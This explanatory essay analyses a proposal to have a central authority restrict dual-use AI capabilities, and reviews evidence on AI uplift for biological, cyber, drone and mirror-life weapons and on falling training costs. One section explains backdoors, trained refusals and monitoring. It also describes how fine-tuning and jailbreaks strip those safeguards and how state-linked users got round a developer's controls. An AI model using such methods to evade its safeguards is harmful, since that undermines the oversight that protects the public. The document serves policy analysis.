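# AI, cheap weapons, and the proposal to restrict dual-use capabilities centrally before releasing AI to the public

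## What does the proposal say?

One proposal, called central processing, would send every powerful AI system through a single authority, which would restrict its dangerous uses and then release it to the public for the rest. An AI system that understands disease well enough to invent drugs may also understand it well enough to help somebody start an epidemic. Governments have long restricted other technologies that serve both civilian work and weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, inspectors track the ingredients of nerve agents and audit factories that use some of them for legitimate products. Advanced AI poses a similar problem, but governments would have to control expertise in the form of software.

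Felix Choussat proposed this in an October 2025 forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* Choussat researches the geopolitics of advanced AI at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, and previously modelled the spread of AI systems capable of producing weapons of mass destruction, according to AI Frontiers' *Felix Choussat*. The post is tentative, but its reasoning is explicit enough to examine. Choussat wrote it in about two hours, meant the title as a real question, and invited readers to find faults. The proposal itself takes up one short paragraph, and much of the rest concerns whether people could live well under governments that monopolise the most powerful AI.

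### The terms

A dual-use capability is an AI ability that people can use both for legitimate work and for making weapons. Fertiliser is also dual-use, because it feeds crops and some kinds can go into explosives.

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers and people use it over a network, so the developer keeps the weights and can refuse access.

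A technology is offense-dominant when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. For example, anyone can throw a stone through a window, but protecting every window in a city would be very expensive. Encryption favors the defender, because a phone can encrypt a message instantly and an eavesdropper may never be able to decrypt it.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. No grandmaster can expect to beat the strongest chess programs, and a superintelligent system would have a comparable lead in biology, engineering and political strategy all at once.

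### The argument

Choussat does not number the premises. Set out in order, they run as follows.

1. AI can design weapons that are cheap and very destructive.
2. The AI that can do this keeps getting cheaper to train.
3. Against some of these weapons there is no practical defence.
4. Someone must therefore stop the weapons from spreading before many people can make them.
5. Powerful AI must therefore pass through an authority stronger than everyone else before others receive it.

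Most of the support for the opening premise comes from *AI and Cheap Weapons* (2025), the first instalment of a series by Choussat. Choussat is most concerned about weapons that are hard to build mainly because they require expertise. Building a biological weapon takes skills that an AI system might supply, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes enrichment plants, which advice cannot replace. Choussat adds weapons that do not exist yet, such as swarms of autonomous drones and mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise). Choussat also lists superintelligent AI, which could serve its owner as an army of strategists and engineers, or could be misaligned and pursue goals its makers never intended.

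Falling costs matter to the argument because they make restrictions harder to enforce. In *How powerful AIs get cheap* (November 2025), the second instalment, Choussat reasons that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so many others will later be able to train what only the richest laboratories can train today. An authority that waits will have to police more people, and police them more intrusively.

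Choussat grants that defenders can win in some domains, such as cryptography, the classic case, but argues that spreading AI widely so that people can protect themselves works only if defence wins in every domain. A single cheap weapon able to end civilisation would make the strategy fail. The post calls such a technology a "black ball", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it.

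The premise requires only one such weapon, which makes it easier to satisfy but limits what it can justify. An indefensible weapon in biology would justify strict control over parts of biology, but would not by itself justify restricting materials science. To justify restrictions across several fields, Choussat needs either a separate indefensible weapon in each field or an AI so general that it could find such weapons anywhere. The post relies on the AI being general, since its main subject is superintelligence and a footnote appeals to weapons that nobody has thought of yet. For the narrower systems that come before superintelligence, the restrictions need a separate justification in each field.

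Choussat argues that prevention must come first because deterrence, the usual alternative, becomes less reliable as more parties are armed. Nuclear states refrain from attacking because each expects the others to destroy it in return. That threat does not stop terrorists who do not mind dying, or someone who releases a misaligned AI by accident.

The authority has to be strong because it must make sure that nobody is building the forbidden technology in secret. Choussat compares this enforcement to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, economic sanctions, and the bombing of Iranian enrichment facilities. Choussat has the US and Chinese governments in mind, and expects them to nationalise the first laboratories that reach superintelligence. Choussat thinks they might then take over the whole AI supply chain, so that every later system serves their joint aims. Choussat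 hesitantly answers the question in the post's title by saying that such concentrated power is necessary and probably tolerable. One reader replied that ordinary people stay free only while they can threaten the powerful.

The last step also requires the authority to prevent everyone else from building a comparable system, because restricting the AI it hands out does nothing about a group that trains its own. Replying to a reader of *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat wrote that the main danger is probably cheaper training, not the voluntary release of dangerous models. Preventing others from building such systems is far more coercive than screening a product before release. If the authority fails to do so, the screening does little more than delay the danger.

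### The passage on central processing

Ordinary people can still use AI under the proposal. The authority must first have the AI "centrally processed and controlled", as Choussat puts it in the October post, so that its dual-use abilities reach the public only in restricted form. A parenthesis names the fields where restrictions would most likely fall:

- robotics
- AI research and development
- biology
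- engineering
- materials science

The word "certain" precedes the list, so Choussat means some applications within these fields and not the fields entire.

Choussat does not defend the selection. The series suggests reasons for part of it: robotics leads to drone swarms, biology to engineered pathogens and mirror life, and AI research to superintelligence and, through it, to everything else. Engineering is so broad that it could cover almost any physical product. Chemistry and cybersecurity are missing, although *AI and Cheap Weapons* lists chemical and cyber weapons alongside biological ones as cases where even human-level help could be enough. The list is probably best read as a set of examples, and a regulator could not use it to determine which capabilities to restrict.

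The proposal's only worked example is a superhuman medical researcher. The public would get an AI that invents wonder drugs, but the program would be "backdoored/pre-aligned/monitored" so that it cannot comply with requests to develop bioweapons. Medicine is a hard case because an AI that is good at drug discovery needs a deep understanding of diseases, the immune system and genetic engineering, and Choussat observes in *How powerful AIs get cheap* that many of the same skills would also be useful for weapons work. The authority cannot remove the dangerous knowledge and leave the medical knowledge intact unless it can show where one ends and the other begins.

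The "cannot" in the example is meant strictly. A model that usually declines would not meet the standard, because Choussat assumes weapons so destructive that one success is too many. Yet in a footnote to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat concedes that developers have no way to guarantee that a model will refuse malicious requests. Choussat adds that even if they found one, someone holding the underlying model could remove the protection by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further. In August 2026, Choussat and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, published *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. It lists jailbreaking, the use of crafted requests to get past a model's restrictions, among the key problems that still lack a robust solution. The medical researcher example therefore describes what the authority would need, which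 nobody yet knows how to build.

### Three devices in one phrase

The slashes in "backdoored/pre-aligned/monitored" run together three devices that work differently and fail differently.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour built into a model that appears only under conditions known to whoever built it. The medical AI might work normally for years, then shut down or give useless answers when a request matched a secret pattern. The authority would have to train this behaviour in before release, make the pattern broad enough to catch weapons work however it was disguised, and keep users from finding or removing the backdoor. Users would also have to accept a product with a concealed control.

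Prior alignment does not depend on keeping anything secret. Developers train a pre-aligned model before release to refuse certain work, no matter who asks. The refusal would have to hold however a request is phrased, even if it is split into harmless-looking pieces, and survive later training by people trying to remove it.

Monitoring means watching how people use a model without changing the model itself. A person or a separate program reads the requests or the answers and steps in when something looks dangerous. This requires continuous access to the traffic, a reliable way to tell weapons work from medicine, and someone with the power to cut a user off. The model can still help with dangerous requests, but monitoring gives someone a chance to intercept that help or find out about it afterwards.

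A backdoor or a trained refusal is part of the weights and is copied with them, so an authority could at least try to build either one into a model that people download. Monitoring is hard to impose once users run a copy on their own hardware, because the authority no longer sees their requests. Choussat does not say whether the three are alternatives or layers of one system. Choussat posted the text twice, on 9 and 27 October 2025, and seems to have changed "aligned" to "pre-aligned" between the two versions. The prefix puts the work before release, which fits the rest of the proposal, but Choussat does not explain in either version how anyone would do it.

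### What the post leaves open

Choussat does not settle who would make these decisions. He considers a US-Chinese coalition the most likely authority, but would prefer some other outcomes, such as guaranteed welfare and political rights for everyone from the moment superintelligence arrives. The post does not identify the officials who would approve a medical model, and it includes no way for a refused applicant to appeal.

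The post also gives no rule for dividing the domains into restricted and permitted uses. "Certain" biology applications could mean a short list of forbidden pathogens or most of modern virology, and restricting the latter would hinder far more research. The post doesn't specify whether a hospital or university that proved its identity and purpose could obtain abilities withheld from the general public.

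The proposal also doesn't specify whether the public would receive model weights or only access to hosted models. Choussat's other writing strongly suggests hosted models. *How powerful AIs get cheap* describes a finished model as a file that fits on a high-end thumb drive and that no government can call back after a leak. Choussat gives the example of LLaMA, which the technology company Meta meant to license only to verified researchers in 2023, but which someone put online within a week. Yet Choussat ends the same essay by hoping that the state will first secure the dangerous technology and then give the public free rein over the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a service that one authority runs and monitors. If the public did receive weights, there would be little monitoring, and the proposal would have to rely on restrictions that Choussat believes fine-tuning can remove.

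Choussat's post compares checking compliance to the work of nuclear inspectors, but the comparison covers only outsiders who might build forbidden systems. The post offers no method for testing whether a released model is unable to help with weapons, or for letting people outside the authority confirm that it added the restriction it announced and nothing more.

Some of these answers may have been meant for later instalments. The series was to cover, in order, dangerous capabilities, falling costs, strategy (including the argument that AI-derived weapons will be offense-dominant), and concrete policy recommendations. The instalments on capabilities and costs came out in 2025, but those on strategy and policy had not appeared by early December 2026. Choussat has written on related subjects outside the series, including nuclear deterrence in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* and drones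 in a July 2026 article for AI Frontiers.

In the piece that comes closest to the missing policy, Choussat and Khoja propose that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the sites and permission to read code, internal messages and records of computer use. They could block work on automated AI research, or forbid training aimed at particular abilities, while still allowing narrow medical systems. This would give an authority a way to check developers, and it would move the restriction earlier, from the finished model to its training. Choussat and Khoja do not explain how anyone would then separate a released model's harmless uses from its dangerous ones.

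## Does AI make weapons of mass destruction cheaper to build?

Choussat's argument assumes that AI can design weapons that are cheap and very destructive. To build a weapon, a group needs know-how, materials, a place to work, and enough time and secrecy to finish. AI mostly provides the know-how. This helps a great deal if the group already has the rest, but a group with no uranium is hardly any closer to an atomic bomb.

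### Expertise and materials

In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat sorts weapons by what stops people from making them. For biological weapons the obstacle is mostly expertise, because even a non-state group could afford a working laboratory and a starting organism. Cyberweapons depend almost entirely on expertise. Nuclear weapons are limited by materials and industry rather than expertise. Chemical weapons fall in between. Governments restrict the ingredients of the worst ones, and Choussat worries that an AI with a strong grasp of chemistry would help people get around those restrictions.

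The distinction is useful because it makes a testable prediction about where AI should matter first. But it is only approximate, since biologists need supplies too, and some companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Choussat calls the physical costs of a nuclear weapon "irreducible", yet the same essay discusses machines that may out-engineer every human being, and a good enough industrial engineer might make the materials cheaper. That is speculation, however, and for now AI should change nuclear weapons least.

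### Aum Shinrikyo

Choussat's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 13 people. The cult had plenty of money, but its attempts to make biological weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. According to Choussat, members could grow the organisms but could not tell a dangerous strain from a harmless one, and the anthrax they grew was a vaccine strain. Their sarin was impure, which limited the deaths. Choussat concludes that with better technical help the cult's weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal", but gives no estimate to support this.

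Other scholars put less weight on missing information. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the difficulty lies in acquiring tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can rarely write down in full, and in organising specialists so that they can pool it. Secrecy hinders both, because members of a covert programme cannot consult outsiders and may not be free to talk to each other. If that explains Aum's difficulties, better instructions would have helped the cult less than Choussat supposes.

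Neither account fully fits the facts Choussat gives. The cult's members could grow bacteria, so a lack of manual skill was not the whole problem. They also failed to discover that they had grown the wrong bacteria. A chatbot might have told them so if someone had thought to ask and had described the problem correctly. But a group that checked its own work and reported the results honestly could have found out without any AI. One failed programme is not enough to establish which of these things was missing.

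### Written tests and attack plans

Researchers have tried to measure AI's contribution by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. They call the difference uplift.

AI greatly improves novices' accuracy on written biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task. The tasks came from eight sets of hard questions on dual-use biology, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.5 times as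 high. Zhang and colleagues report a factor of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. That comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. The AI models often did better alone than the people using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people with it scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit AI would have provided. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right information.

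Planning an attack is closer to carrying one out than answering questions is, and the results for planning are weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study led by Amazon in which 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third started with the search engine and revised its plans with the AI on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with AI from the start and in plans revised with it.

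Only the radiological plans met that standard. When people revised the chemical plans with AI, some operational aspects improved but the science did not. The biological plans showed the least uplift, which fits poorly with Choussat's argument, because missing expertise is supposed to matter most in biology. The standard is strict, though, so a real effect could fall short of it. The nuclear task was to smuggle nuclear material, so its result provides little evidence about bomb design.

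Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are informed guesses about what would have worked. In biology, the lowest of the experts' average estimates was a 7% chance that the AI-assisted plans would get as far as a release, compared with 23% for the radiological plans. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and when the test was repeated, the uplift no longer crossed the threshold. Gupta and colleagues describe an older trial by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, that compared teams planning biological attacks with and without AI. It found no significant difference, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

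### Novices in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of AI assistance with real laboratory work. Earlier trials were short or had at most ten participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. Their five tasks used a virus that does not cause disease, and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

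Few people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

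Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have hindered people a little or more than doubled their chances. The trial was too small for tasks this hard. So few people finished them that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

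Even a 1.4-fold gain could matter if it multiplied across several steps, since three such gains would give about 2.7. But the team estimated a gain of only 1.3-fold for the whole central sequence, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. One possible reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every step, with or without help.

A panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected more. Before the results came out, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the panel thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The top of Active Site's range is about half that uplift.

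### Why test scores run ahead of bench results

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but novices with access to o3 and its rivals then did only about as well in the laboratory as novices with a search engine. A co-author of the trial described this puzzle in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

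Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Some techniques are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

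Another part is that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports how researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, went back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which takes no manual skill. Only 29 people in the AI group had both the right pieces and a method that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people finished the task, so about 41% of those who reached the bench with a sound plan succeeded, roughly twice the rate the original count implied. Poor bench work therefore explains fewer of the failures than it first seemed to.

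Some of the failures therefore came from the AI's advice rather than the novices' bench skill, and the advice is improving. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written requests better. A repeat of the trial today might well find more uplift. Bench skill still mattered to some extent, though, because 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed, and those 29 may have been abler than the other participants to begin with.

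Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier practical skill is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects to treating all practical skill as a single obstacle. It estimates that an unsupervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. It argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills, so most people's inexperience offers little protection. Active Site's results support the paper on how fast people learn. More than half of the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the trial's designers had expected to be difficult. But about 94% of participants failed to complete the central sequence, which casts doubt on the claim that basic skills are enough.

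AI systems that do laboratory work themselves show a similar gap. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a 2025 study in which AI assistants for a type of high-powered microscope answered questions about the field well but did not reliably do competent laboratory work. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can design experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, and the best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. The most common experimental error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was to accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives, which is much the same mistake Aum's members made with their anthrax.

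Most of the people in these trials were beginners, but people with a biology degree may gain more from the same model because they can ask better questions and spot more of the bad answers. AI could also help them use software they never learned. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on choosing specialist programs for biological design and running two of them. Many of the models scored around 80% at picking a program for a plainly stated function, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could run both programs, but not reliably.

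There is little evidence from actual misuse that AI makes these weapons cheaper to build. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic thought the cases showed that researchers linked to hostile states keep getting round its controls, not that its models were about to enable an attack, and it admitted that the researchers' intentions were hard to judge. States can already pay for expertise, so cases like these are weak evidence that AI would let poorer groups build biological weapons.

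### Hacking

The evidence is better in cybersecurity, partly because researchers can let an AI model attack real software on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in. Most of the debate in 2026 has been about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and at first gave only to selected organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, brings together the public evidence. It separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program, and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to take control of the machine.

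The improvement in exploitation was clear. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large lead, but if the trend has held, an ordinary leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level by about November 2026.

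The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered organisations up to $100 million in free use of its models to search their own software, and earlier models might have found as many flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited and had already been examined with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and identifies serious flaws more accurately. That would still save time for attackers as well as defenders.

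The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had improved significantly at simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn noted that the institute could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

So AI is making a once-scarce kind of expertise cheaper. It is less clear whether the result counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Choussat has in mind attacks on power stations, communications and government command systems, many of which run outdated software. The benchmarks measure success at gaining access to computers, which is far short of causing mass casualties. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first, provided they get it in time and install the fixes.

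### Drones

Choussat's July 2026 article, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, argues that a massacre by drone requires less sophisticated AI than a lawful military strike. This claim is about robotics and does not depend on superintelligence. Militaries still use human pilots for most small attack drones because, on a confusing battlefield, a drone has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. A drone used to kill civilians indiscriminately would only have to find its way around and recognise a human being, and Choussat points out that reconnaissance drones could already do both indoors in 2022.

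Choussat considers the objection that air defences would stop the drones. By his figures, three quarters of the drones that factories now produce never reach their targets. He expects this share to fall because jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot or its navigation signal, and an autonomous drone needs neither. Nets, interceptors and energy weapons can protect particular places, but he doubts that anyone could cover a whole city with them. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate how many drones would get through. His evidence also comes from a war between armies, and a terrorist group would have much less opportunity to practise.

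One commenter on the article argued that identifying targets would remain the critical limit, because attackers nearly always want to spare somebody, and those who do not can already use gas, disease or an ordinary siege. Choussat replied that terrorism and deterrence are the exceptions, since both aim to threaten large numbers of civilians. He added that discriminating drones will always cost more than indiscriminate ones, which gives people a reason to build the indiscriminate kind. Another commenter asked what was new, given that international law already forbids using conventional weapons this way. Choussat answered that drones are unusual because their parts are hard to embargo and any buyer can claim a civilian purpose.

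If Choussat is right about drones, they are a cheap weapon that central processing would do little to prevent. The software that steers such a drone is small, runs on cheap chips, and in large part already exists, so screening the most powerful AI models before release would not restrict it. Choussat also doubts that export controls on components would do much, given how poorly they have worked against Russia. More advanced AI could make matters worse by designing smaller drones or coordinating large swarms, and an authority could try to restrict those capabilities, but the weapon the article describes does not need them.

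### Mirror life

The most extreme weapon on Choussat's list is a mirror bacterium, a hypothetical organism. Many of the molecules of life could come in a left-handed or a right-handed form. All known organisms use the same forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems might miss it because they recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations could not infect it. Choussat thinks it could kill most humans, either by infecting them or by destroying the plants and insects they depend on.

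The alarm about mirror organisms started outside AI research. In December 2024, a group of scientists, including some who had once hoped to make mirror cells, published a warning in *Science*, which *AI and Cheap Weapons* quotes. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger is not extraordinary, that funders should refuse to support such work, and that governments should consider controls on some of the technologies needed for it. They estimated that the ability to create mirror organisms was at least a decade away. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set limits. Limits are harder to set for mirror-image molecules than for whole organisms, because the molecules cannot reproduce and some could make long-lasting drugs.

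Choussat adds that AI with superhuman skill in biology could take over the difficult experimental steps and put the project within reach of far more people. No study has tested this. AI could shorten the decade that the scientists estimate if it speeds up biology in general, but models that score below 50 out of 100 at designing experiments do not look ready to run a programme that no human team has completed. It is also unclear why anyone would build a weapon that would kill its makers too. Choussat suggests a desperate government that wants the ultimate deterrent, a cult that wants the world to end or misjudges what it has made, and a misaligned AI that the organism could not infect. One of these would be enough, but the case so far rests entirely on reasoning about an organism that nobody has made.

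### How strong the evidence is in each field

The evidence that AI is replacing scarce experts is strongest for hacking, although hacking is also the least likely of these threats to count as a weapon of mass destruction. This evidence supports restricting some cyber capabilities, at least until defenders have repaired their systems, but it does not by itself support treating AI as a threat to civilisation.

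The evidence on biology is moderate and probably out of date. AI clearly helps untrained people on written tests. The best estimate is that it helps them slightly in the laboratory, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make some of their errors. It would be a mistake for a government to treat the trial as proof of safety, or high test scores as proof that amateurs can now make pathogens. Trials with current models, and with people who have some training, would be more informative than further written tests.

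Researchers have studied chemical weapons much less. Amazon's trial found no scientific uplift for them. Aum was well funded and made the nerve agent sarin without AI, but made it badly, so AI might still help such a group. Amazon's trial confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, and only in written plans. An attacker would still need the radioactive material. There is no good evidence that AI has made nuclear weapons cheaper, which is what we would expect from Choussat's distinction.

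The drone threat is plausible and needs no breakthrough, but little of it depends on AI that a central authority could withhold. Mirror life would justify very strict control if AI made it possible to create, but nothing yet shows that AI has. Of all these fields, biology gives Choussat's proposal the best support, because the possible harm is enormous and what attackers lack is at least partly advice, which restrictions on a model could block.

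## How quickly do dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available?

Withholding a dangerous capability from the public works only while nobody else supplies it. How long that lasts depends on two costs. The cost of training the best AI model usually rises each year because the richest laboratories keep buying more chips, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling because chips and training methods improve.

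In *How powerful AIs get cheap*, Choussat shows how one improvement can both spread an existing capability and help the leading laboratory build a larger model. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 1,000 chips, and someone finds a method that needs only 100. Everyone with 100 chips can now train that model. The laboratory with 1,000 chips can use the same method to train a model ten times larger, which may have new dangers.

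### What a fixed ability costs over time

If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of g every year, then:

cost after t years = starting cost / g^t

Choussat estimates that g is about 3, meaning that costs fall by two-thirds each year. A training run that costs $10 billion today would then cost about $41 million after five years (10 billion divided by 243), which a startup could raise, and about $1.5 million after eight (10 billion divided by 6,561), which a wealthy cult could pay. These figures depend heavily on g. If g were 2, so that costs halved each year, the same run would still cost about $39 million after eight years.

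The formula covers one successful training run. It leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and it assumes that everyone gets better chips and methods as soon as they exist.

### Choussat's estimate for an AI scientist

Choussat applies this reasoning to an AI that could replace an expert scientist, including one who knows how to make biological weapons. He takes the amount of computation from a 2023 estimate by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's work from an expert's.

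Choussat explains the idea with biased coins. To be 90% confident that a coin is biased, a judge needs about 168 flips if it lands heads 60% of the time and more than 16,000 if it lands heads 51% of the time, because a smaller bias takes more evidence to detect. For a language model, the equivalent of the bias is how much worse it predicts the next word than a perfect predictor would. Researchers know roughly how this shortfall shrinks as computation grows, so they can extend the trend until a judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell the AI's writing from an expert's. Choussat infers that the AI would then have the expert's skills. The estimate comes to 10^35 operations, about ten billion times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023.

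Choussat then converts operations into dollars. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient every year since 2014, but he discounts this by a third because progress in areas such as image generation may not help language models. With hardware improvements included, the effective computation a dollar buys roughly triples each year. He expects progress to slow around 2040, and caps the total gains at about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms. He concludes that a leading laboratory could afford the AI scientist by the early 2030s, and that the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. In a hypothetical example set in 2035, a startup raises $110 million and trains one.

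These inputs do not produce those dates. Choussat elsewhere puts the cost of reaching GPT-4's performance at $100 million, and ten billion times that is $10^18. If that fell threefold each year for twelve years, it would still be about $1.9 trillion in 2035, about 17,000 times what his startup raises. Even with both kinds of progress at their caps, the run would cost $400 billion. His dates would fit a requirement of around 10^30 or 10^31 operations, so he may have used a lower figure for the dollar estimates. He calls 10^35 operations an upper bound in one place and the most likely amount in another.

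A lower figure is plausible. Choussat points out that human scientists learn to write papers without reading billions of them, so better algorithms should need far less data than the method behind the estimate assumes. The abilities of existing models support his point. At the rate of progress he assumes, 10^35 operations would still cost hundreds of times the world's annual economic output in 2026, so every existing model has used a tiny fraction of that. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models already outperform experts with PhDs on some chemistry and biology tasks. Models still score poorly at designing experiments, so they are not complete scientists. But somebody planning an attack needs help with particular problems, and an AI could give that help long before it could write a convincing paper in every science. The 10^35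 figure is therefore of very little use to a government deciding when to act, and direct tests of what models can do are a better guide.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Most people who obtain a powerful model will download one that somebody else paid to train. How soon they get a dangerous capability therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

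Three organisations have measured the gap repeatedly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and then GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI compared both models' hacking skills with those of earlier closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

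| Evaluator and date | Open-weight models | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months | |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | | 6 to 7 months |

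The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not to questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Estimates based mainly on public benchmarks therefore probably understate the lag.

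People also measure the lag in different ways. Most estimates ask how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used this method and found that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because its score of 51 matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the best closed model already scored 60, and nobody knew how long an open model would take to gain the other nine points. Estimates also usually count from a closed model's release, although the company's own staff have had the model for longer.

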